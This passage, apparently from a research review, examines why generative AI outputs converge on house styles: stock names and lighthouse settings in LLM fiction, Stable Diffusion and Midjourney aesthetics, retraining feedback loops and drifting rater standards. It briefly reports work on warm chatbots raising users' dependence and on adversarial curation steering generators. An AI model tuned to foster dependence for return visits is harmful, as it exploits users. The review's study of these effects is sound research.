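The researchers then asked every version which story was better in each of 200 pairs from the other family. No trained version's preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as one percentage point. The estimate is imprecise because the test used only ten prompts, and an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs remains possible. OLMo-2's base model slightly preferred predictable stories, by about 2.6 points on an average pair, so some of that preference existed before tuning. Zephyr's base model showed no clear preference.

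These results are consistent with typicality bias, because Zhang and colleagues' claim is about the preference data, and this study trained the models to write rather than to judge. The study does show that a model can learn to produce familiar prose without learning to choose it much more often. The results come from two small model families and may not hold for larger models or for models trained specifically as judges.

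The results depended on the question asked, as they did when people rated music. When the researchers asked which story was more creative, every trained version failed a simple check that both base models passed, in which stories were paired with copies whose words were in random order. Zephyr's imitation-trained version chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. The researchers suspect that it responded to "creative" as if the word meant merely "unusual". Most of the other trained versions tended to choose whichever text came first.

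The same study suggests that typicality and quality are hard to separate. The researchers tried to make pairs of stories that were equally good but differed in predictability, then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. Three of the eight less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic, such as a river that appeared on a map and was missing from it a line later. A rater who rejects such a story may be responding to the mistake rather than to the story's unfamiliarity.

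The researchers had also asked Zephyr for a story with a probability under 10%. The stories were no less predictable than usual, and the researchers thought they were melodramatic, citing apocalypses and hidden rooms. This was a weak test of verbalized sampling, which asks for a set of answers and works better with larger models, but it shows that asking for something unlikely can produce another cliché.

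### Elias, Elara and the lighthouse

Homogenization is especially easy to see in fiction because names are easy to count. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. They gave each model five plain requests, such as "Write a story", 1,000 times each. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51%, "keeper" in 48%, and the name Elias in 26.5%. Elias was about 900 times rarer in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels.

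The models drew on a shared stock of settings and characters, but the characters varied more from model to model than the settings did. Elias appeared mostly in stories by Google's models, Mara in those by OpenAI's, and Elara in those by OLMo 3, the Allen Institute's model. Anthropic's Claude rarely used any of the three, but gave 56% of its stories the title "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The repetition extends to phrasing. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, list sensory clichés such as "a shimmer of light", intensifiers such as "profoundly", and the formula "It's not X, it's Y". They chose to study names as an extreme case that is easy to measure. Their measure is the probability that two characters picked at random share a name. If name *i* belongs to *c* characters out of *N*, this is

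$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose ten stories have one main character each. Four are called Elara, two are called Elias, and the other four each have a unique name. The measure is (12 + 2)/90, or about 16%. It doesn't require a list of suspicious names, so it also detects unexpected repetition.

In 44,782 stories from 20 models, the average with ordinary prompting was 7.3%, about what one would get by drawing every name at random from a list of 14. When the best-known names were banned, the models repeated other names instead, so a ban can add little variety. The output also became stranger because the models invented more names, which cut the share found in civil registries by more than half.

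Keeping a record of past names worked better. The model writes a story with blanks for the names, then suggests five sets of names with a probability for each. The system selects a set with a chance proportional to its stated probability times *e* to the power −λ*s*, where *s* is the sum of how common its names have been. Suppose two names have stated probabilities of 60% and 40%, but 20% of past characters have the first name and none have the second. If λ is 10, the first name's chance drops to 17%.

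This reduced the average chance of a shared name to 0.4%, while the proportion of real names stayed close to its original level. Because the system updates its record after every story, it keeps moving on to other names, as a bored audience would. But it doesn't escalate towards stranger names, because plenty of ordinary ones are available.

### Do ratings or examples cause the sameness?

The lighthouse stories are unusual because researchers can trace them to their source. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo 3's training data, and Hamilton and Mimno searched it for the 11 words. Of the 78,958 stories they found in the data used after the initial training on ordinary text, only 3,053 (about 4%) contained any of the words.

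Roughly 70% of those stories were among the examples that OLMo 3 learned to imitate. But the words appeared in a larger share of the stories in later stages: 3.0% for imitation, 8.0% for preference optimization and 10.9% for reinforcement learning. At first sight, this suggests that stories with a lighthouse were preferred.

The percentages can't establish that the preference pairs taught the model to write about lighthouses, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the winning story in each pair. If the losing stories mentioned lighthouses just as often, the pairs would not have favoured them. Comparing the winning and losing stories would be a simple way to check.

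The preference wouldn't have to be strong, however. Raising a kind of story from 4% of the output to 88% multiplies its odds by about 190. With β at 0.125, that requires a reward advantage of 0.65 points, equivalent to raters choosing such stories 66% of the time. Ratings could therefore explain why lighthouse stories dominate, but nobody has shown that they are the cause.

Typicality bias alone doesn't explain well why OLMo 3 uses the name Elara so often. The name appeared about once per million words in the web fiction the model was first trained on, 108 times per million in the stories used in later training, and more than 6,600 times per million in the stories it wrote. A preference for text to which the base model assigns high probability should have worked against such a rare name, unless the rest of the story was conventional enough to make up for it. The later training data must have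 introduced the habit, or at least greatly strengthened it.

Imitation doesn't fully explain it either, since OLMo 3 used the name about 60 times as often as those stories did. But many of the training stories were fan fiction or adult fiction, while Hamilton and Mimno's prompts left the subject open. A fairer comparison would use only training stories written for equally open prompts, where lighthouses may have been more common.

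Hamilton and Mimno also suggest, but didn't test, that developers may have trained the model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the lighthouse as a safe choice. If that ruled out nine-tenths of the training stories but none of the lighthouse ones, the lighthouse share would rise from 4% to 39% without anyone preferring a lighthouse.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares three versions of OLMo 3's later training and finds that the stage at which diversity falls most depends on the data. Diversity fell most during imitation when the examples to imitate came from only two other models, and during preference optimization when they came from a wider range of sources. On some tasks, nearly all the narrowing came from removing wrong answers, while on others most of it was a loss of variety among correct ones.

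Imitation doesn't always narrow a model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models start out more varied than the text they are supposed to match, and that fine-tuning on that text can bring a model's variety closer to the text's, whether it starts too high or too low. The result therefore depends heavily on the examples. If they come from models already tuned on preferences, imitation can also pass on the effects of earlier ratings, so imitation and ratings aren't fully separate causes of narrowing.

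People who rate stories one at a time may have no reason to mark them down for being alike. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser in which help from AI improved the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. A reader can enjoy a story about a lighthouse keeper called Elias and give it a high score without knowing that thousands of other stories have the same character.

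## House styles across releases and feedback loops

People who use an image generator for months may see thousands of its pictures and could get bored with its style, whereas someone who reads one lighthouse story has no reason to be bored with lighthouses. If developers ask these long-term users to rate pictures for the next version, their boredom with the old look could influence the new one. If escalation appears anywhere, it should therefore appear over successive releases, but no published measurement shows that it does. Researchers have measured how similar the pictures are, while the evidence on boldness comes mostly from company announcements and users' impressions.

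### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

*Quantifying Stylistic Convergence in Stable Diffusion Models*, a master's thesis from Utrecht University, compares versions 1.5, 2.1, XL and 3.5 of Stable Diffusion. It uses three measures of similarity to compare pictures generated from five controlled sets of prompts. CLIP similarity mostly reflects what the pictures show. DINO, a network trained on pictures without captions, responds more to visual structure. DiffSim compares the activity that two pictures cause inside a diffusion model. None of the three isolates style, so agreement between them is more convincing than any single result.

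Early versions of Stable Diffusion had only a weak default style. Newer versions had a stronger one, especially when prompts gave little guidance. The style was particularly strong in Stable Diffusion XL, whose pictures looked alike even across different categories of prompt. Version 3.5 followed the same trend, but sometimes more weakly. This is evidence of homogenization rather than escalation, since pictures can grow more alike without growing bolder. The versions also differ in size, design and training data, so comparing them can't show how much of the change came from human ratings.

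Pictures that users made and shared online showed the opposite trend. Those from models based on Stable Diffusion XL varied more in style than those from models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Many of these models are fine-tunes, which users have trained further on pictures they chose. The thesis suggests that fine-tunes, better control and users' habits may all have widened the range again. Users also write their own prompts and choose what to post, so it is hard to tell how much the fine-tunes contributed.

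Community models may add less variety than their number suggests. In *Spot the Pipeline*, Disley (2026) showed 15 experienced users 25 pictures that five tools had made from plain prompts, such as a cosy living room, and asked which tool had made each. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The users recognized FLUX.1-schnell 48% of the time and Z-Image Turbo 45%, but Stable Diffusion XL only 24%. They did no better with two popular community models from the Stable Diffusion family, Juggernaut (23%) and RealisticVision (12%), and mistook RealisticVision for Juggernaut more often than they recognized it.

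The two studies are compatible, because fine-tunes could produce similar pictures when a prompt leaves the style open and still help users get different styles on request. Disley's test was also demanding, because a user may see that two pictures differ without knowing which tool made which, and there were no example pictures to learn from.

### Midjourney's rating parties

Midjourney, a commercial image generator, comes closer to the conditions for escalation because its developers keep collecting new ratings from its users. Before releasing V7, they invited users to a "rating party" (Midjourney, *V7 Rating Party!*), and they did the same for V8. Users see two pictures made from random community prompts and click the one they find more beautiful, or skip the pair if they aren't sure.

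The rating rounds had different purposes. The first V8 round used deliberately plain or even bad pictures. Midjourney's *V8 Rating Party!* explains this as a way to learn what new things the community wants. A later round moved from learning what is bad to learning what is good. The last round showed strongly different aesthetics to calibrate the system that adapts pictures to each user's taste.

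Users also keep rating images between releases. The company used ratings collected during V8.1 to improve V8.2. It asked users to rank unprocessed high-resolution pictures because earlier rounds had never used the full resolution. In 2024 it made V6.1 the default to collect as much data as possible for later models, according to The Decoder.

Unlike most of the passing visitors to DarwinTunes, these raters can remember earlier versions, but the format may still hide their boredom. Someone tired of glossy pictures can't vote against them in a round that contains only plain ones. The skip button is for people who can't decide, so skipping doesn't mean "neither". The round with strongly different aesthetics is more likely to reveal boredom, since a bored user could choose an unfamiliar look over the usual one.

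Midjourney also held a ranking round with pictures from all its versions before V7 became the default in June 2025. *Rank images from all time!* says many people still felt "enchanted" by earlier models, perhaps by the colours of V3 or the textures of V5, and that the company hoped to bring back some of that look. If users' taste had simply escalated, the old pictures should have seemed tame. Their appeal could come from nostalgia, or people may have been bored with the old look and recovered while using other versions. Comparing the votes of long-time users with those of newcomers would help explain the appeal, because newcomers have no old favourites to return to.

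### How the default look has changed

Users can change how much of Midjourney's house style they get. The stylize setting runs up to 1,000, and higher values add more of the generator's own styling at the risk of straying from the prompt. Raw mode removes the default styling, according to Midjourney's model guide, *Version*. Personalization uses a person's own ratings to adapt the pictures to their taste. For V8, Crosley's *Midjourney V8 Prompting* recommends combining a trained personal profile with stylize at 1,000.

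Users who are bored with the house style can turn on Raw or train a profile on stranger pictures, while everyone else still gets the usual look. The default may therefore stay the same even if escalation happens within one person's profile.

Descriptions of Midjourney's default style suggest that it has been stronger in some releases than in others. In March 2023, Midjourney said V5 had more diverse outputs and a wider stylistic range. Seven weeks later it called V5.1 "more opinionated (like V4)", as Willison (2023) reports in *Midjourney 5.1*. According to Crosley in *Midjourney V8 vs V7*, V7, released in April 2025, supplied its own lighting, colours and mood when a prompt was vague, while V8 leaves more of those choices to the user. Crosley describes V8.1, from April 2026, as calmer by default and V8.2 as bolder.

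Midjourney's *Version 8.2* says images from V8.2, the latest version, should be "more creative, bold, sophisticated, edgy and fresh" and thanks users for the ratings that made this possible. That description is consistent with escalation, but it would also fit almost any update a company wanted people to try. The move towards a bolder look also came right after a move towards a calmer one, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

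Some users see a long-term trend towards more detail. A post on the blog thesephist compares a few hundred pictures from Midjourney V6 and DALL-E 2, an older OpenAI generator. The writer found DALL-E 2 more inventive with colour and more likely to focus on one subject, while Midjourney filled the whole frame with detail and interpreted prompts literally. The writer attributes this to people judging pictures side by side. Shops set televisions to their brightest because the brightest one stands out on a wall of screens, and people comparing two pictures may likewise choose the more vivid one without wanting every picture to look like that.

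Boredom is not needed to explain any of this, just as it is not needed to explain why record companies made songs louder. The writer calls the comparison of Midjourney and DALL-E 2 informal, and the two generators also differ in design and training data. The writer also found Midjourney's use of colour flatter than DALL-E 2's, which fits poorly with the post's argument that preference tuning makes pictures more colourful.

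Midjourney lets users choose among several versions, so researchers could measure the trend directly by running the same prompts through each version with the same settings and comparing saturation, contrast and detail.

### Retraining on the pictures that users keep

Users can influence later generators without taking part in a rating party. Ferbach and colleagues give an example from Midjourney, which made four pictures for each prompt and let the user request a larger copy of one. A public dataset called JourneyDB contains only the pictures that users enlarged, so anyone who trains a generator on it is training on those users' choices, even though they only wanted a larger picture.

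Suppose 2% of a generator's waterfall pictures have rainbows, and users would choose a picture with a rainbow over an equally good one without 60% of the time. If each user picks from a very large number of pictures, and developers train the next generator only on the picks, every round multiplies the odds of a rainbow by 1.5. The share with rainbows reaches 54% after ten rounds and more than 98% after twenty.

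Ferbach and colleagues prove a general version of this. If users choose among *K* pictures and the reward never changes, then from one round to the next

$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[e^{r}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_t[e^{r}] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $r_*$ is the highest reward the starting generator can reach. The average therefore keeps rising as long as pictures differ in reward, and it rises at least in proportion to how much they differ. With the waterfalls, progress is slow while rainbows are rare, fastest when nearly half the pictures have one, and slow again once almost all of them do. The variance also rises before it vanishes, so the generator's output can become more varied in the early rounds.

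Variation in reward eventually vanishes, but other variety can remain. If users care only about rainbows, the waterfalls can still differ in every other way. But a selection rule can have side effects. In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues selected small photographs by how confidently a classifier recognized their subject, whatever it was. Some subjects are easier to recognize than others, so the mix of subjects became more and more uneven.

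Adding real pictures in each round stabilizes the process. In the same experiment, when real photographs made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix of subjects stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose before levelling off. In the waterfall example, where 2% of the real pictures have rainbows, the share of generated pictures with rainbows settles at about 4% if half of each round's training pictures are real, and at about 71% if only a tenth are.

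Ferbach and colleagues can guarantee that the generator stays within a fixed distance of the real data only if users' picks make up less than 1/*K* of the training pictures, where *K* is the number of pictures users choose from. With four pictures to choose from, the limit is a quarter. Real data offers less protection against sabotage. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* found that a limited amount of real data did not stop people from maliciously choosing pictures to steer a generator away from the general taste.

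### Users whose taste changes between rounds

The assumption that a picture's reward is fixed fails when users tire of similar pictures. Suppose a rainbow's advantage shrinks as rainbows become common and disappears once half the waterfall pictures have one. Retraining then brings the share to about half and keeps it there, so users' boredom preserves variety. As in the earlier escalation model, the pictures would escalate only if users who had grown used to single rainbows wanted something stronger, such as double rainbows, and the generator could produce it.

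Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let users' taste change in the opposite direction. If *w* is a list of how much users like each feature of a picture, and *f* is the average of those features in the generator's latest output, then after each round

$$w_{t+1} = (1-a)\,w_t + a\,f_{t+1}.$$

With *a* at 0.01, taste moves 1% of the way towards whatever the generator now makes. The rule resembles the one Curmei and colleagues used to model the mere-exposure effect.

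Wei and colleagues prove that when developers train only on users' picks, any kind of picture with distinct features can take over if it starts with a large enough advantage. Users then like it best, and the generator makes nothing else. Their simulations began with a generator that made ten classes of small photographs about equally often. When the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, airplanes grew from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When they initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. When real photographs made up 90% of each round's training data, all ten classes stayed near their original shares in both cases.

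The simulated taste moved at only 1% a round in those runs, so it could go at most 18% of the way in 20 rounds. Most of the takeover therefore came from the initial preference, as it would with a fixed reward. Wei and colleagues report the same pattern at other speeds of change, but they didn't test users whose taste moves away from what they see.

The choice of real data mattered as well as the amount. In one test, the goal was for each of four classes, including frogs and ships, to keep at least 8% of the output. When an even mix of real photographs made up half the training data, all four classes fell short. A mix chosen to favour those classes kept all four above 8% when it made up only a third. Developers could likewise preserve unpopular styles by adding more examples of them, without waiting for users to get bored with the popular ones.

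### Sameness without ratings

Pictures can also converge when nobody is choosing them. In an experiment published in the journal *Patterns*, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau had Stable Diffusion XL make a picture from a prompt, then had LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, caption it. Each caption became the next prompt, for 100 rounds.

The researchers started the loops with 100 varied prompts of up to 30 words. Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that the loops ended in 12 recurring themes, including gothic cathedrals, stormy lighthouses, sports and urban nights. One prompt, about a prime minister trying to sell a fragile peace deal, first produced a man in a suit against newsprint, then a classical library by the 34th picture, and finally a luxurious sitting room with red sofas. The loops also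 converged with longer prompts, more randomness, and other pairings of four image generators and four captioning models.

No one rated the pictures during the loop, and the models didn't learn between rounds, so neither boredom nor new preference data can explain the convergence. Hintze thinks much of it comes from the training pictures, which reflect what people like to photograph. Elgammal (2026), in *Visual elevator music*, adds that a caption always leaves something out, so the loop keeps only what survives repeated translation between words and pictures. Elgammal led the earlier work on a generator rewarded for avoiding recognizable styles.

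A few stock scenes can take over even if no one prefers them. Suppose that in each round an unusual picture has a 4% chance of turning into a stock scene, while a stock scene has a 1% chance of turning into something unusual. In the long run, 80% of the pictures are stock scenes, and after 100 rounds less than 1% of the starting picture's effect remains. A stock scene lasts 100 rounds on average and then changes abruptly. In the experiments, which ran for up to 1,000 rounds, some loops similarly settled on one theme and suddenly switched to another several hundred rounds later.

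Other loops have settled even faster. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) used CLIP embeddings to measure how similar each picture was to the one before it. The similarity was generally above 0.75 from the second round onwards, except in loops that began with a text prompt for happiness. This only compares pictures within a single loop, so it doesn't show whether different loops end up in the same place.

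A loop can also drift towards stranger pictures. In an example from *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), GPT-4o described the pictures and DALL-E 3 drew them, starting from a child playing with a frisbee on a beach. By the seventh round the sky had become multicoloured and futuristic. By the tenth, people in long cloaks stood in organized groups beneath glowing, interconnected shapes. If these pictures had come from successive releases of a generator, they would have looked like escalation, even though no one had tired of the earlier ones. A rise in strangeness is therefore weak evidence of habituation unless researchers also know how the raters changed.

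Ratings may still have influenced the generators before the loops began, through preference tuning or aesthetic filtering of the training pictures. Running the same loop with tuned and untuned versions of one generator would show how much the tuning contributes.

Elgammal concludes that cultural stagnation is already happening, because so much online material now passes through systems that summarize, rank and regenerate it. The experiment can't support such a strong claim. People usually give a generator a new request each time, and those requests can interrupt the convergence, much as real pictures do in retraining. The size of this effect depends on whether people keep asking for unusual things.

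### Do audiences learn to expect polish?

Users who want unconventional pictures may stop asking for them, according to *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression*, a conference poster that accompanies work on unconventional prompts by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026). They call this "reversed alignment", meaning that users adapt to the model instead of the model adapting to them. Someone who asks for a blurred or sorrowful picture and keeps getting a glossy one may come to think that good pictures are glossy, and change the request. Polished pictures also fill people's feeds until audiences treat that look as normal. Those audiences' choices then enter the next set of preference data, and the next generator becomes more polished still.

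This is a hypothesis. Guo and colleagues tested generators and reward models, but didn't measure whether people's taste changed after seeing polished pictures. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased writing assistants shifted users' opinions on a topic. That makes some influence on taste plausible, but taste in pictures may not change the same way opinions do.

The mere exposure effect would support the hypothesis at first, but habituation would eventually counter it, so audiences could come to expect polish and later tire of it. Researchers could test this by showing one group mostly polished pictures for several months and another group a wider range, then regularly asking both to choose between polished and rougher pictures from unfamiliar sources. If Guo and colleagues are right, the first group should choose polish more often than the second, by a growing margin. If the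 first group gets bored with polish, that margin should shrink and eventually reverse.

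## Raters whose standards change

Audiences may come to expect polish or tire of it, and either change can influence a generator through the people who rate its output. Recent studies followed people judging AI output over weeks or months and found that some of their judgments changed. Most of this evidence comes from text, and much of the change may have causes other than boredom.

A user who once accepted a generator's glossy portraits may start to reject them for different reasons. She may be bored, in which case an unfamiliar style would please her more even if the pictures were no better made, and a few months away from glossy portraits might restore some of their appeal. Her standards may have risen because she has seen better generators, in which case she wants better portraits, which can still be glossy. Or the glossy look may have acquired a stigma as a sign of AI, in which case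 she wants pictures that nobody would suspect were AI-generated.

Each complaint requires a different change to the next generator. A bored user needs a new style, while a user with higher standards needs the same style done better. A user put off by the stigma of AI needs only a generator without the features people associate with AI. Of the three complaints, only boredom matches the habituation in Martindale's theory.

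### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, get answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. They can also vote for a tie or say that both are bad. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used these votes to examine a common complaint that AI assistants get worse after their release. Companies sometimes change a model without changing its name, but users may also come to expect more.

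To rule out changes in the models, the researchers kept only votes on pairs in which both models had fixed versions, meaning they either had downloadable weights or were dated releases that vendors describe as unchanging. That left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs, from May 2023 to August 2024. The researchers compared earlier and later votes on the same pair, so the arrival of better models on the site couldn't directly affect the result.

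The share of votes calling both answers bad averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs received at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose for all fourteen from the first period to the second, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Across the whole site, the share of rejections hardly changed, going from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though the answers had become much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against a typical one from May 2023.

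The share rose by 1.30 points a month even for easy English requests, which makes it less likely that the rise came from people asking harder questions. It also rose during periods when the site's voting page stayed the same, and for models whose answers stayed about the same length. The share rose in all 28 versions of the analysis, though the rise was not statistically significant in the version limited to frequently repeated requests. The public log doesn't contain the requests themselves, so the researchers couldn't compare votes on identical questions.

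### Regular voters and newcomers both became harsher

Ratings can also fall because different people are giving them. Sceptics may have replaced early enthusiasts, for example. The log identifies each voter by a code based on a network address, which let the researchers follow 24,508 codes for at least a month. Unlike most DarwinTunes listeners, these voters kept coming back, and their own rate of rejecting both answers rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points.

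Later newcomers also arrived with higher standards. The chance that a newcomer's first vote rejected both answers from a given pair rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they joined. In the earlier escalation model, newcomers always start from the same baseline. Arena's newcomers had probably used other chatbots, so developers can't assume that new raters have no earlier experience.

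Raters also seem to have become harsher with experience on the site. Within the same month, people who had already voted at least ten times were 2.56 points more likely to reject both answers than those who had voted fewer times. But seeing a strong model's answer in one vote did not make people harsher in the next, which suggests that their standards depended on experience over a longer period.

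The researchers interpret the pattern as rising standards. They think people compare each answer with the AI they have known, which kept getting better. Boredom could produce the same votes if regular users had tired of how chatbots write and newcomers had already tired of it elsewhere. Newer models were both better and different, so it is hard to tell whether voters wanted improvement or novelty. Voters may also have learned to notice mistakes they once overlooked. Comparing votes on requests for stories with votes on requests for code could help detect boredom, because a stale style should matter more in a story.

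### The choice of winner stayed the same

From January to August 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model about 66.5% of the time, with no trend up or down, even as the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share had fallen in 2023, but the site had far fewer votes then.

The researchers explain the difference with a threshold. Let $q_A$ and $q_B$ be the quality of the two answers as a voter perceives it, and *r* the lowest quality she will accept. She rejects both when

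$$\max(q_A, q_B) < r,$$

and otherwise picks the better one. If she gives the answers 6 and 5, she picks the first when her threshold is 4 and rejects both when it is 7. She thinks the first is better in either case. To choose between two answers on a screen, she doesn't need to remember any standard, but she does need one to decide that neither is good enough.

In 2024, the higher threshold evidently removed the stronger model's wins and losses at about the same rate. If the rates had differed, that model's share could have changed.

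This is a real example of shared dissatisfaction cancelling out for generators tuned on paired choices, as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. A win rate of 66.5% corresponds to a lead of about 0.69 points. A reward model trained only on votes with a winner would have learned roughly that lead from both the January and the August votes. Tuning would have pushed a generator in the same direction, just as strongly, and developers would have noticed only that fewer votes had a winner.

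Verdicts of "acceptable" or "unacceptable" would give a different signal. Suppose the reward is the chance that a rater accepts an output of quality *q*:

$$P(\text{accept}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(q-r)}}.$$

In an invented example, raters with a threshold of 0 accept outputs of quality 1 and 3 in 73% and 95% of cases. Raising the threshold to 2 lowers these rates to 27% and 73%, which roughly doubles the gap between them. If a generator starts out making the two outputs equally often and is tuned with β at 0.1, it would make the better one 90% of the time under the lower threshold and 99% under the higher one. Rising standards strengthen homogenization here because they increase the advantage of the output raters already preferred.

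Developers can measure a shared drift if they keep some old outputs in every rating round. Of the 18 unchanged models with the most votes, 17 appeared to have become significantly worse, and the average trend for the 18 was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the researchers then subtracted the monthly changes in pairs that didn't include it, and the average fell to 0.19. An image company could make a similar correction with a fixed set of pictures. The set would need to include other styles, because subtracting a drift measured only on house-style pictures would also subtract any boredom with them.

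### A moderately friendly AI was the most appealing

Arena's voters chose when to visit and what to ask. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) controlled what people saw by randomly assigning each participant one version of an AI for a month. They altered the language model Llama-3.1-70B with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to its internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. The five versions ranged from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (very warm).

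The study enrolled 2,028 British adults. They talked with their version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, either about personal matters or about government policy. After each conversation, they rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was.

The +0.5 version had the most appeal, and the +1 version did worse. In the first conversation, the two warm versions together scored 11 points higher for engagement than the two cold ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions lost 0.17 points per session while the cold ones gained 0.19. Personal conversations were also more engaging than political ones at first, but lost that advantage over the month. Helpfulness ratings did not show this pattern between the warm and cold versions, so people had not simply become harsher about everything.

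The preference for a moderate dose resembles Berlyne's inverted U, and warmth may well add arousal potential. But Kirk and colleagues did not measure arousal potential, and they instead explain the drop in preference at the highest doses by comparing it to the uncanny valley, the discomfort people can feel around robots that look almost human. A very warm chatbot may also be a poor example of what people expect from a machine, as the typicality account would suggest.

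The changes over time fit the curve less well. If repetition moves a stimulus to the left, the cold versions, which were already below the peak, should have become less appealing, but people came to like them more. Mere exposure could explain why the cold versions gained appeal, and habituation could explain why the warm versions lost it. The curve also predicts that the warmest version should have improved with repetition, but we can't check this because the reported trend combines it with the moderate version.

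The experiment couldn't test escalation directly, because each participant used only one version. But its ratings suggest that developers would have less reason to add warmth after a month than on the first day. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings from single conversations overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run. Habituation affected warm and cold versions differently, so it might well show up if experienced users compared the two side by side.

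Language models have grown warmer over successive releases. Kirk and colleagues had another model score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Raters with fixed tastes could have caused this apparent escalation. The median 2025 model was at about 0.28 on the scale of the five versions, still below the most appealing level, so people could have kept preferring warmer models without getting used to the warmth.

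Across the whole study, 23% of participants also came to want the AI more while liking it less. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, especially in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and it rose more steeply with the warm versions. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern among 114 people over more than a year, whose dependence on AI rose while both their positive and negative attitudes weakened. A company that tuned its AI to increase return visits might therefore keep a style that users had begun to rate lower.

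### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

Ratings can also shift over a few weeks without a clear direction. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate seven research ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Six ideas in each round came from an AI. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times.

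The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01. This is weak evidence that the scientists' standards moved together. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is stronger, since one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise. The importance they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity did not change significantly, much as Arena's voters kept choosing the same winners.

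Unlike Arena's voters, who became harsher, the scientists if anything became more generous. Familiarity with the ideas might have raised their ratings, so the researchers had a separate group of 24 people rate all seven ideas again in the second round. This group's ratings rose by an average of 0.13 points (interval −0.24 to 0.51). This gives no sign that repetition alone raises ratings much, but the group was too small to rule out an effect close to the original 0.44.

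The researchers also tuned an AI evaluator on the first round of ratings and used it to choose the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the old ones, but 0.16 points lower after the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea. They conclude that tuning had produced only a temporary improvement. However, the interval for the adjusted difference, −0.77 to 0.45, also includes the original gain. The study supports repeating some items in every round more strongly than it supports the claim that tuning failed.

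### Words that give a writer away

Stigma can change writing quickly. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) studied nearly 1.3 million abstracts posted to the preprint site arXiv between 2018 and 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" became much more common after ChatGPT's release. In March and April 2024, other researchers publicly identified a number of these words as signs of AI writing, and the use of several of the best known began to decline at about that time. The use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. That word is too common to make a reader suspicious, and the paper that had pointed it out received less attention.

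Another team attributed the decline to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta reply that use of the words started to fall too early for that. The two proposed causes are only about a month apart, and a new model could have prolonged a decline that embarrassment had started. Still, boredom with ChatGPT's prose is unlikely to have reduced use of the words on published lists in particular.

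Authors did not avoid these words everywhere. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) found "underscore" in about 20% of the full-text papers from 2024 in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical research. Of the papers that used "delve", 59% also used "underscore", up from 1.3% in 2022. Figures for a whole year may not show a decline within it, and authors may take more care over an abstract than over the rest of the paper.

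Authors can also keep using a phrase that annoys readers. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) report in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* that "rather than" was about seven times as common in language-technology papers in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the researchers judged 1,000 uses without knowing where each came from. They marked 11.5% and 8.3% of the randomly chosen 2026 uses as annoying, compared with 1.6% and none of the 2019 uses. When authors posted new versions of their 2026 papers, the phrase was at least as common as before.

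Repetition during the task can't explain the gap between the years, because the old and new uses appeared in random order. But one of the two raters reported becoming more sensitive as the work went on, and in a later session marked 17.9% of the 2026 uses as annoying. The other rater's figure fell to 5%. The uses marked as annoying more often belittled the alternative they rejected.

Raters in open preference datasets, both people and language models, tended to favour answers containing the phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that it can make a single answer seem careful, and that its drawback appears only when it recurs throughout a long text. A rater comparing two short answers never sees that repetition. Ratings could plausibly create a house style that readers dislike in this way, but the role of this effect here is uncertain. In Tulu 3, whose training stages the researchers compared,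 preference tuning did not make the phrase more common.

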